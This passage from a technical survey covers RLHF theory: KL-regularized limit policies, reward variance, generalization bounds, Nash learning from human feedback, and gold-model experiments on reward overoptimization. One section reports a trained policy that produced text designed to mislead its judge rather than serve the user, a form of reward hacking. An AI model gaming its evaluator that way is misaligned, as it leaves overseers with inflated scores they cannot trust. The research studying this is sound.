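$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} - \beta + \lambda = 0.$$

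The last two terms are the same for every response, so they only affect the overall scale. Solving for the probability gives the limit policy

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)}, \qquad Z_r(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This policy is the only optimum because the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes the formula as a generalized form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. The formula is the same whether the reward reflects human preferences or an automatic check of correctness.

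What happens if we want a high $u$ but train on $g$? A lemma in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) makes this easy to calculate. It shows that the shortfall of any policy equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the limit policy. Training on $g$ leads to $\pi_g$, so the regret that remains under $u$ is

$$J_u(\pi_u) - J_u(\pi_g) = \beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim d}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_g(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_u(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

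The number of training steps does not appear in this expression. The regret is zero only if, for each prompt, $g$ and $u$ differ by the same amount on every response.

Suppose the starting policy produces each of the four invented summaries of a medical consultation with probability 1/4, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Summary | $u$ | $g$ | Limit under $u$ | Limit under $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9 | 0.7 | 88% | 9% |
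| Fluent, with the drug error | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 24% |
| Correct, but padded | 0.7 | 0.9 | 12% | 66% |
| Empty headings | 0.1 | 0.2 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

An idealized optimizer called mirror ascent shows how training reaches these limits. Each step improves the objective while staying close to the current policy. For a fixed reward, the policy after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{s_t r/\beta}$, where $s_t = 1-(1-\eta\beta)^t$ rises from 0 towards 1. With $\eta\beta = 0.1$ and training on $g$, the regrets (including the KL penalty) are:

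| Steps | Regret under $g$ | Regret under $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 0.299 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.228 |
| 50 | under 0.001 | 0.234 |

The optimizer converges quickly, and a theorem to that effect would be correct. But the regret under $u$ stays above 0.2 and rises slightly after the first few steps. A better optimizer would only reach the same policy sooner.

The limit also depends on how much the rewards differ, so two reward functions can rank all responses identically and still lead to different limits. In the earlier two-response example with $\beta = 0.25$, changing the rewards from 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.65 and 0.60 reduces the share of the better response from 88% to 55%.

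### Slow progress under an accurate reward model

The derivation assumes that training can set each probability freely. Real training changes a neural network's parameters by following a gradient, and the objective is not concave in those parameters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how long this training takes.

The key quantity is reward variance, the variance of the training reward over the policy's own responses. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that low variance makes the higher derivatives small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training starts. Their theorem says that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power $-1/3$. Reducing the variance by a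 factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The theorem assumes exact gradients and an infinitely small learning rate.

This lower bound applies to increases in any reward function, including $h$ and $u$, whichever one the training uses. If the training reward has low variance, improvement by human standards will therefore also be slow. High variance does not guarantee fast improvement under $h$ or $u$.

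Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the same order as the ground truth. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model under which progress is arbitrarily slow. They also construct one that gets almost every ranking wrong but leads to fast progress, because it scores one good response far above everything else. The proof assumes a policy with a separate parameter for each response, which no real language model has. A related theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

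In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the ground truth. They relabelled 80% of the UltraFeedback training set, a collection of prompts with ranked responses, according to ArmoRM's scores. They then trained five reward models on these labels, varying how many of the training pairs came from the starting policy. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores compressed, so that it ranked every pair correctly but had low variance. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against each of the six reward models, and directly against ArmoRM.

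The squeezed version had a reward variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained reward models. The ArmoRM score rose much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one of the trained reward models raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in ArmoRM score after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the starting policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations are based on only six points, one of which is a reward model built to be accurate but to raise the score slowly.

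The less accurate reward models lost their advantage with longer training, as the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner with them and could fall. This fits the formula for the limit policy, since variance affects how fast training proceeds and errors in the reward change the policy it converges to.

"Better" in these results always means a higher ArmoRM score. Razin and colleagues found similar patterns with a different reward model as ground truth, so the effect on speed is less likely to be a quirk of ArmoRM. But this doesn't establish that people would have preferred the resulting responses.

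### Generalizing from a finite set of prompts

An optimizer may find the best policy for its training prompts and still do badly on new ones. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds this loss. In the paper, $n$ is the number of prompts, not preference labels, and the learner can look up the true reward of any response. The theorem involves no comparisons or fitted reward model, so it leaves out the step where human feedback would normally enter.

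They assume that the true reward is linear, which means that $r^*(x,y) = \langle\theta^*, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, a weighted sum of fixed features $\phi$ with unknown weights $\theta^*$. The candidate policies are the limit policies of all such rewards,

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle},$$

with the KL weight set to 1 by rescaling the reward. For a set $S$ of training prompts, the gradient of the objective is then

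$$\nabla J_S(\pi_\theta) = V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^* - \theta),$$

where $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features under the current policy, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient vanishes at $\theta^*$ whichever prompts are in the sample. If the prompts vary the features in every direction, it vanishes nowhere else, and a finite number of prompts is enough to identify $\theta^*$ exactly.

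Real prompts probably leave some directions out, so Li and colleagues assume only that every feature vector lies close to the directions the training prompts cover, within a distance that shrinks as $1/n$. Their proof uses algorithmic stability, which means bounding how much the trained policy's performance on any prompt can change when one training prompt is replaced with another. If one prompt makes little difference, the policy cannot have overfitted much. The resulting bound on the shortfall $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)$ is of order $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts halve it. The rate does not depend on the number of features, but the constant can be large if the prompts cover some directions much better than others.

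For actual training algorithms, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the number of steps $T$ grows. It is of order $T^{-1/4}$ for gradient ascent and $T^{-1/8}$ for the stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time. Shrinking the term to $n^{-1/2}$ takes about $n^2$ steps for gradient ascent and $n^4$ for the stochastic version. With 10,000 prompts, that is $10^8$ and $10^{16}$ steps, ignoring constants. The result applies to the policy with the smallest gradient during the run, which may not be the last one. The experiments are simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, and their results agree with the predicted trends.

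More prompts bring the policy closer to $\pi_{\theta^*}$, where $\theta^*$ describes whatever reward the learner can look up. If a model $g$ supplies the reward, the limit is the best policy for $g$ across all prompts. Linearity can be a reasonable assumption for such a model because many reward models end in a linear layer, but the policies would have to use the reward model's features. That reason for assuming linearity doesn't apply to human preferences. Li and colleagues warn that ignoring this kind of mismatch in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

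### Equilibria of a preference model

A reward function gives each response one score, so it cannot represent a judge with cyclic preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward with a preference model $P(y \succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to $y'$ as an answer to the prompt $x$. The paper suggests starting with a language model prompted to compare two answers, then refining it on human comparisons.

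Averaging over prompts and both policies' responses gives $P(\pi\succ\pi')$, the rate at which $\pi$ wins against $\pi'$. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This defines a game between two policies whose win rates add up to 1. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by switching to a different policy.

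An equilibrium exists even when preferences are cyclic. An example from Munos and colleagues has three responses and three equally large groups of people. One group always prefers $b$ to $a$, another $a$ to $c$, and the third $c$ to $b$, and each group is indifferent on the other two pairs. Overall, $b$ beats $a$, $a$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $b$, each with probability 2/3. Since every response loses to another, the equilibrium is a mix, as in rock-paper-scissors. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival policy.

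The general argument uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. If policies can randomize over finitely many responses, the highest win rate one player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate its opponent can hold it to. Both players have the same options, so this rate must be 1/2. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every rival. This holds even if preferences are not transitive.

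Fitting a reward to the same population gives a less stable result. If the group preferring $b$ to $a$ shrinks by one percentage point and the other two grow by half a point each, the fitted Bradley-Terry reward is then highest for $a$ by a small margin. Reward maximization without a KL penalty therefore always picks $a$, even though $b$ beats $a$ about 66% of the time. The equilibrium hardly moves, giving $a$ and $b$ about 33.8% each and $c$ about 32.3%.

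With a KL penalty on both players, Munos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*\mid x)/\beta},$$

which is the formula for the fixed-reward limit with a response's win rate against the equilibrium policy as its reward. The win rates come from the judge, so a different judge generally means a different equilibrium. The two kinds of limit can differ even for a Bradley-Terry judge. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, note that they coincide if the players compete over the log-odds of winning instead of the probability.

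The algorithm Nash-MD reaches the equilibrium by mirror ascent. In each round the policy learns to beat a blend of itself and the starting policy. After $T$ rounds, with a suitable step size,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2(T+1)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, about 80,000 rounds guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01. The guarantee holds for the last policy, so developers don't need to store and average earlier policies. It assumes a known preference model and exact updates of every response's probability.

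Munos and colleagues tested neural-network versions on a summarization task and used Google's PaLM 2 Large model to compare the results. A policy trained only to beat the starting policy did so 94% of the time, but it lost to the strongest Nash-MD policy 84% of the time. That Nash-MD policy also beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. They caution that this last comparison is not a fair test of the two methods, because one used a preference model and the other a reward model.

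In practice the learner must also estimate the preference model from labels. Ye and colleagues gave the first guarantees for this problem with a KL penalty, and Wu and colleagues improved the rates. Their online regret grows with the logarithm of $T$ instead of its square root, and their offline method needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their greedy method fits a preference model and uses that model's equilibrium directly, without optimism or pessimism. This works because the KL penalty keeps the probability of every response within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its probability under the starting policy, so labels on the starting policy's responses cover every possible equilibrium. The impossibility result of Huang and colleagues for general preferences does not apply because it concerns a goal without the penalty.

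The improved rates have very large constants when the penalty is light. The offline bound for general preferences contains a factor of $e^{8/\beta}$, which is about 3,000 at $\beta = 1$ and about $5\times10^{34}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. In the simulations, which used $\beta = 1$ and six possible responses, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with optimism, but its regret grew at a similar rate.

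### What the equilibrium promises

Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium policy satisfies $P(\pi^*\succ\pi')\ge 1/2$ for every rival policy $\pi'$, so no rival beats it on average according to the judge that defines $P$. Ye and colleagues show that learned policies win at least $1/2-\varepsilon$ of their comparisons when the penalty is negligible. Individual responses can still lose, and the guarantee sets no minimum standard of quality, since it only compares policies with one another.

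Suppose the judge's preferences in the consultation example follow a Bradley-Terry model with the scores $g$. The padded summary then beats each of the other three more than half the time, so the equilibrium policy always produces it. Replacing the reward with a game removes the assumption that the judge is consistent, but it does not change what the judge prefers.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives a guarantee about utility by also assuming that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and labels pairs by a Bradley-Terry rule based on them. Up to sampling error, the equilibrium policy then achieves at least 92% of the best average utility available at the same KL distance from the starting policy, if each user would prefer a response of utility 1 to one of utility 0 about 73% of the time. If utility differences count ten times as much in the labels, so that users almost never prefer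 the response of utility 0, the guaranteed fraction falls to 20%. More reliable labels weaken the guarantee because near-certain choices reveal little about how strongly each user cares. The guarantee is about the utilities of whoever labels the pairs, so labels from a judge would not yield it for users.

In their experiments, Ye and colleagues used a preference model built on Meta's LLaMA3-8B both to label the training pairs and as the ground truth in evaluation. Under this model, their online method beat an offline baseline in 78% of comparisons. They also had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with GPT-4's own on a different set of prompts. The online policy won 17.7% of these comparisons and the offline baseline 9.4%. The online policy therefore also did better under a second judge, although the equilibrium theorem covers only the preference model.

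An equilibrium computed with a judge that differs slightly from the people it stands for can lose to a rival under those people's true preferences. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) studies methods that sample several responses from a fixed policy and choose among them with an imperfect preference model. Suppose the policy gives ten responses with equal probability, and the model's preference probabilities have a root-mean-square error of 0.04 on random pairs. The paper's lower bound then implies that, for any method relying on the model, there are true preferences consistent with this error under which some rival wins at least 57% of the time. The proof reverses one close comparison, so that a response the model ranks first narrowly loses to another. Even with unlimited computation, the method cannot tell from the model alone which of the two responses people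 prefer.

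## What experiments put in the place of the true reward

In an experiment, one source can stand in for $r^*$ to generate the preference labels and another to score the trained policy. Each source can be a group of people or a model, which gives four combinations.

| Labels from | Final scores from | What the experiment can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | people | whether the whole method produces responses that raters prefer | whether the raters are right |
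| people | a model | whether training on human labels raises the model's scores | whether a low score comes from poor training or from a judge that disagrees with the labellers |
| a model | people | whether raters like what a policy learns from the model's preferences | how much of a shortfall is estimation error, unless the labelling model scores the policy too |
| a model | the same model | whether an algorithm reaches low regret under the reward behind its labels | anything about human judgment |

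The first and last rows match the theorems, which use the same reward for training and evaluation. The summarization experiment of Huang and colleagues belongs in the second row because it trains on human comparisons and uses GPT-4o as the judge.

Some experiments use additional models for the final scoring. For example, *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses three open-weight language models to compare its policies' summaries with a baseline's on 1,000 prompts. Additional judges help only if their errors differ from those of the model that produced the training labels.

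### The gold-model experiment of 2022

Gao and colleagues studied how the true reward changes as a policy is optimized further against a learned reward. In place of the true reward they used a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the winner. They also tried drawing the labels at random, but this gave noisier results. They trained learned rewards with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each.

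The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest learned reward, without changing the policy's parameters. They measured how far each method moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$ as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

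With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, two simple curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods, but in both curves $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ the later loss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it predicted the results at longer distances, up to $n = 60{,}000$.

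Larger learned rewards had a smaller $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels, learned rewards of every size predicted labels little better than chance. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

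Why does the gold score fall at all, instead of levelling off? Random error in the learned reward cannot explain it. Suppose that the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of learned reward then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, this is 0.8 points. The gain is smaller than it looks, but it never turns into a loss. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the learned reward no longer tracks the gold reward.

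Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected the responses that policies produced during training and paired each with a response from the starting policy. They sorted the responses by whether every token (a word or piece of a word) was a plausible continuation according to the reward model's training data. When every token was plausible, the learned reward ranked the pair the same way as a gold model, which stood in for the true reward, in 75.9% of cases. For other responses, the two rankings matched in 58.1% of cases, not far above chance. These responses became more common as training went on.

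Dai and colleagues' remedy gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value. They prove that an idealized version of training then improves the policy at every step, as measured by the training reward, until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. They describe their gold score as "the actual human objectives", but it is a model's output, so the drop from 75.9% to 58.1% measures only the estimation gap.

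### The case for gold models

Experimenters use a gold model mainly to avoid the cost of human comparisons. It takes about 4,900 comparisons to distinguish a policy that wins 52% of them from one that wins 50%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Doing this at 50 points of a training run takes about 245,000, and fitting curves like those above requires many runs.

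A gold model also makes experiments repeatable, because another group can load it years later and get the same scores. Human raters may no longer be available, or may judge differently the second time. A gold model also makes it practical to repeat runs with different random seeds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which retrains the reward model over several rounds, uses eight seeds for most of its configurations.

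A gold model also narrows down the possible causes of failure. If a policy trained on human labels performs poorly, the cause may be too few labels, inconsistent raters, raters who changed their standards or a weak optimizer. When one model both provides the labels and scores the policy, only the learned reward and the optimizer remain. Negative results are then especially informative, because an algorithm that overoptimizes even with a perfectly consistent labeller is unlikely to do better with people.

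*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* labelled its pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. It justified treating this model as a proxy for human labellers with a weaker argument, that the model was much larger than the learned rewards. The difference in size makes it likely that the learned reward will copy the gold model imperfectly, as it would human judgment, but it doesn't show that the gold model is close to human judgment.

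### A theory paper's own test

Xiong and colleagues tested their algorithms with UltraRM-13B, which they call the ground-truth reward model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on prompts from Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people seek help. The offline methods learned from about 77,000 response pairs labelled by UltraRM. The hybrid method started with 25,000 of these pairs and added 52,000 new labels over three rounds, so every method used the same number of labels. UltraRM then scored the policies on 5,000 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared them with the DPO baseline on 100 prompts, with ties counted as half a win.

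| Method | Average UltraRM score | Wins against DPO, by UltraRM | Wins against DPO, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.15 | – | – |
| Rejection sampling | 2.25 | 54% | 53% |
| Multi-step rejection sampling | 2.59 | 63% | 57% |
| Hybrid | 2.67 | 67% | 65% |

Both rejection-sampling methods fit a reward model to the labels and use it to select new responses for DPO training. GPT-4 ranks the methods in the same order as UltraRM, but with only 100 prompts, chance could have a large effect on the results. The hybrid method had 42 wins, 13 losses and 45 ties. Counting ties as half a win, the 95% interval for its win rate is roughly 58% to 71%. For multi-step rejection sampling the interval is about 49% to 64%, so GPT-4's judgments don't clearly show that this method beats DPO.

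Xiong and colleagues also used UltraRM to choose the DPO baseline, because the DPO policy with the lowest validation loss was usually not the one with the highest gold score. This makes the comparison harder for their own methods. A developer who trains on human labels has no such reward function for choosing between policies.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe UltraRM's training data in *UltraFeedback*. They collected about 256,000 responses from 17 models and had GPT-4 score each for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They then added three datasets of human preferences, including the Anthropic collection from which the test prompts came. The "ground truth" is therefore partly an imitation of GPT-4. When GPT-4 later agrees with UltraRM about which policy is better, some of that agreement may arise because UltraRM was trained on GPT-4's scores.

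UltraRM picks the preferred response 71.0% of the time on the human labels in the Anthropic collection, and 65.2% of the time on question-answering comparisons that Cui and colleagues kept out of its training data. Two people also agree on only about 70% of such comparisons, according to Xiong and colleagues, so these scores are weaker evidence against UltraRM than they may seem. But accuracy does not separate random disagreement from consistent bias, which a policy can learn to exploit.

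Length is a plausible example. The hybrid method's average response grew from 161 tokens in the first round to 263 in the third, and Xiong and colleagues say this may account for part of the gain in reward. The other methods averaged between 240 and 275 tokens, however, so the final length was not unusual. In a larger experiment with UltraRM as the labeller, their policy won 30.5% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, which also acted as the judge, and 24.2% after a correction for length. They suggest that UltraRM may favour longer responses.

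### Which assumptions a model labeller satisfies

Replacing people with a model changes how well the theorems' assumptions hold, often for the better.

| Assumption | People as labellers | A frozen model as labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Each response has one fixed reward | doubtful, since raters disagree | true for a reward model, doubtful for a judge that compares pairs |
| The labeller never changes | false over a long project | true while the weights and the prompt stay the same |
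| The candidate rewards include $r^*$ | probably false | easier to approach with models of the same family |
| Rewards lie in a known range | nobody knows the scale | the experimenter can compute the scores |
| Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model | approximate at best | true if the experimenter draws labels from the formula, false if the higher score always wins |

The third assumption, realizability, comes much closer to holding when a model plays the true reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that the true "human" reward generally lies outside the class of functions that the learner can fit. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model and the learned rewards all had the GPT-3 architecture. A 3-million-parameter network still cannot reproduce a 6-billion-parameter one exactly, but the two probably learn many of the same features.

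The theory of Xiong and colleagues assumes a reward between 0 and 1, but the rewards in their experiment span a wider range. The average UltraRM score was 0.27 for a policy with supervised fine-tuning only and 2.67 for the best policy, so the range must be at least 2.4. In the $\chi$PO bound, increasing $R_{\max}$ from 1 to 2.4 would raise the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ from about 7 to more than 120. An experimenter could shrink the range by dividing all the scores by a constant, but labels drawn from the smaller scores would be noisier.

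Noise-free labels, as in the 2022 experiment, violate the last assumption. They show only the order of the rewards, not the size of the differences between them.

In the earlier two-response example with $\beta = 0.25$, rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 have a different optimal policy from rewards of 0.65 and 0.60. A Bradley-Terry labeller would prefer the better response in 62% of comparisons in the first case and 51% in the second, so enough labels would distinguish the cases. A noise-free labeller always prefers the better response, so it produces the same labels in both. Any policy an algorithm learns from those labels therefore has regret of at least about 0.019 in one of the two cases, even with unlimited data.

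The damage depends on the training method. Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the learned rewards, so their scale doesn't matter. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, where scale matters much less than in the example. They also rescaled each learned reward afterwards to match the gold model's confidence on held-out pairs. But experiments with noise-free labels probably understate how many labels a learner would need from people, because it takes extra labels to average out people's inconsistencies.

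### When optimization reaches the gold model's own errors

Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their fitted curves might break down once models could. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such behaviour in a policy with only 8 billion parameters, and it inflated the scores from both the learned reward and the gold model.

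The gold model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller judges were trained on these scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. When policies were trained against the direct judges, the training judge's scores rose nearly to the maximum while the gold score fell, as in 2022. Policies trained against the reasoning judges kept improving under the gold model, which would count as a success in a standard gold-model experiment.

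Liu and colleagues then read about 100 outputs of one of these policies. The policy consistently produced text designed to mislead the judge instead of carrying out the user's request. Rewriting the gold model's instructions to target this behaviour did not stop it from working. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on creative-writing prompts.

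In this experiment, optimizing the learned reward also produced a high gold score, so the estimation gap did little harm. The loss came from the substitution gap. A regret bound under the gold model could have held by a wide margin for a policy that was useless to people. The second judge had the same weakness, although it was a different model from another benchmark.

### Scaling laws for generative judges

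Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran a similar experiment on story writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* and were unusually careful about what the gold score means. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the preferred one. The gold model's choices matched the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. Its labels on other story pairs were then used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which supplied the preferences for online DPO.

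On the fixed set of human-written stories, judges that reasoned first matched the gold model's labels more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. Their average advantage across all eight settings was 126 Elo points (Elo is a rating scale computed from wins and losses). The two types of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality even among versions of the same judge. A version that matched 79.2% of the gold labels trained a better policy than a later one that matched 82.3%.

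This is almost the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found, since their reasoning judges led to higher gold scores. One explanation that fits both results is that judges lead to higher gold scores when they work more like the gold model. The gold model in the story experiment gave only a verdict, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiment the gold model reasoned, and the reasoning judges had learned from its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out learning from the gold model's reasoning, policies overoptimized as they had with the direct judges. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility for their own results, that the gold model and the verdict-only judges share preferences inherited from the models they were built on, but they had not tested it.

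Raychev and colleagues tested whether another judge agreed. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family compared the best outputs of the two types of policy on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The policies trained with verdict-only judges won 42 of the 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%), a result they call inconclusive.

The gold ratings imply a larger advantage. In those two settings the peak ratings differed by 135 and 269 points, which correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82% on the usual Elo scale. With the second judge, the win rates were 42.5% and 62.5%. Part of the shortfall may be due to noise in the second judge, which pulls win rates towards 50%. The outputs were also taken at each policy's highest gold rating, and picking a maximum tends to exaggerate differences.

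No human rater scored the policies' stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy with the higher gold rating opened with the same line, which suggests that the gold model missed a fault readers would notice. Raychev and colleagues list further limits. The validation of the gold model, the judges and the policies all reused the same 1,000 pairs or their prompts, every model came from the Qwen3 family, and the main experiments covered only creative writing. They describe their result as optimization towards a specified learned reference.

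### A task with a known objective

A simulator can provide a standard that is independent of the judge and takes little compute, which language tasks lack. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained a small control network, from comparisons alone, to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad and finish on the left half. In one condition the comparisons came from the true objective. In the other they came from a language-model judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which was given text descriptions of the flights and the goal in plain words.

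| Source of comparisons | Runs | Landed | Crashed | On the left half, among flights without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objective | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first version of the descriptions | 5 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge, improved descriptions | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

Policies trained with the judge learned the requirement very well, while those trained on the simulator's standard reward, which ignores the requirement, finished on the left only 52% of the time. But training with the judge did not reliably teach policies to land. The 27% landing rate is an average over five runs that varied widely, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 32 percentage points. Yu had planned to add more runs only if the landing rate reached 80%, so the experiment stopped there.

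In a check before training, the judge picked the correct flight in 98% of comparisons between a left landing and a right landing. But an untrained policy almost always crashes, so early in training the judge mostly had to compare crashes with each other, which the check had not covered. The first descriptions left out speed and leg contact, so the judge could not distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Even with improved descriptions, it chose correctly in only 53% of pairs of nearly equal crashes.

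A Bradley-Terry labeller also labels close pairs almost at random, so near-random labels on such pairs are not a flaw in themselves. In separate runs on the standard landing task, Yu flipped about 25% of the labels. The final score fell only from 262 to 258 when the errors were on close pairs, but dropped to 70 when they were spread evenly across all pairs. The judge's errors on close pairs were more harmful than Yu's flips because close pairs made up most of the early data, which left the policy with little to learn from.

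The reference reward a model supplies also depends on the prompt. On the standard task, the same judge was right about 65% of the time when it compared two flights directly. When it scored each flight separately from 0 to 10, the scores gave the right order only 57% of the time, counting ties as half right.

The simulator's objective is also an imperfect stand-in for $u$. In the standard task, flights that reached the time limit counted as failures, but in 76% of those Yu examined, the craft was already standing still on both legs. It had received no landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly. In the last row of the table, 43% of flights ended at the time limit, so the true success rate may be higher than 27%. The crash rate of 30%, against 2% with true comparisons, is harder to explain this way.

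### Human ratings

Researchers more often add a second judge than ask people to rate a policy after it has trained against a model. Liu and colleagues came close to the latter by reading outputs themselves, but they did not have raters compare the outputs blind.

*CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate learning pages, compared its reward with human ratings on 128 pages. Two models of different sizes each produced eight pages for each of eight prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. This difference of 0.29 does not by itself imply any regret, since a constant excess cancels out when policies are compared. The excess does harm if it is larger on the kind of page that the policy learns to produce. The averages cannot show whether it is, because the sample mixed weak pages from a small model before reinforcement learning with strong pages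 from a large one. Testing this would require comparing the reward with human ratings of the same model's pages before and after training.

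## When low regret under one reward implies low regret under another

Low regret under a judge's reward $g$ carries over to the intended utility $u$ to a degree that depends on how $g - u$ varies across responses.

### The transfer identity

For a trained policy $\hat\pi$ and any comparison policy $\pi^*$, adding and subtracting $g$ in the expected rewards gives

$$J_u(\pi^*) - J_u(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{\big[J_g(\pi^*) - J_g(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{regret under } g} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[u-g] - \mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[u-g]}_{\text{transfer term}}.$$

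If the labels come from $g$, a regret theorem bounds the bracket. The transfer term is the extra shortfall when we measure regret under $u$ instead. The identity also holds when both objectives include the same KL penalty, because the penalty cancels.

The algebra is the same as in the earlier split of regret into errors of the learned reward, with $g$ in place of $\hat r$. However, collecting more labels from $g$ shrinks the errors of $\hat r$ but does not change $u-g$.

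In the consultation example, training on the judge produces the padded summary ($g=0.9$, $u=0.7$), while the best summary under $u$ is the short one ($g=0.7$, $u=0.9$). The regret under $g$, measured against the short summary, is −0.2 because the judge scores the padded one higher. The transfer term is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4, so the regret under $u$ is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2.

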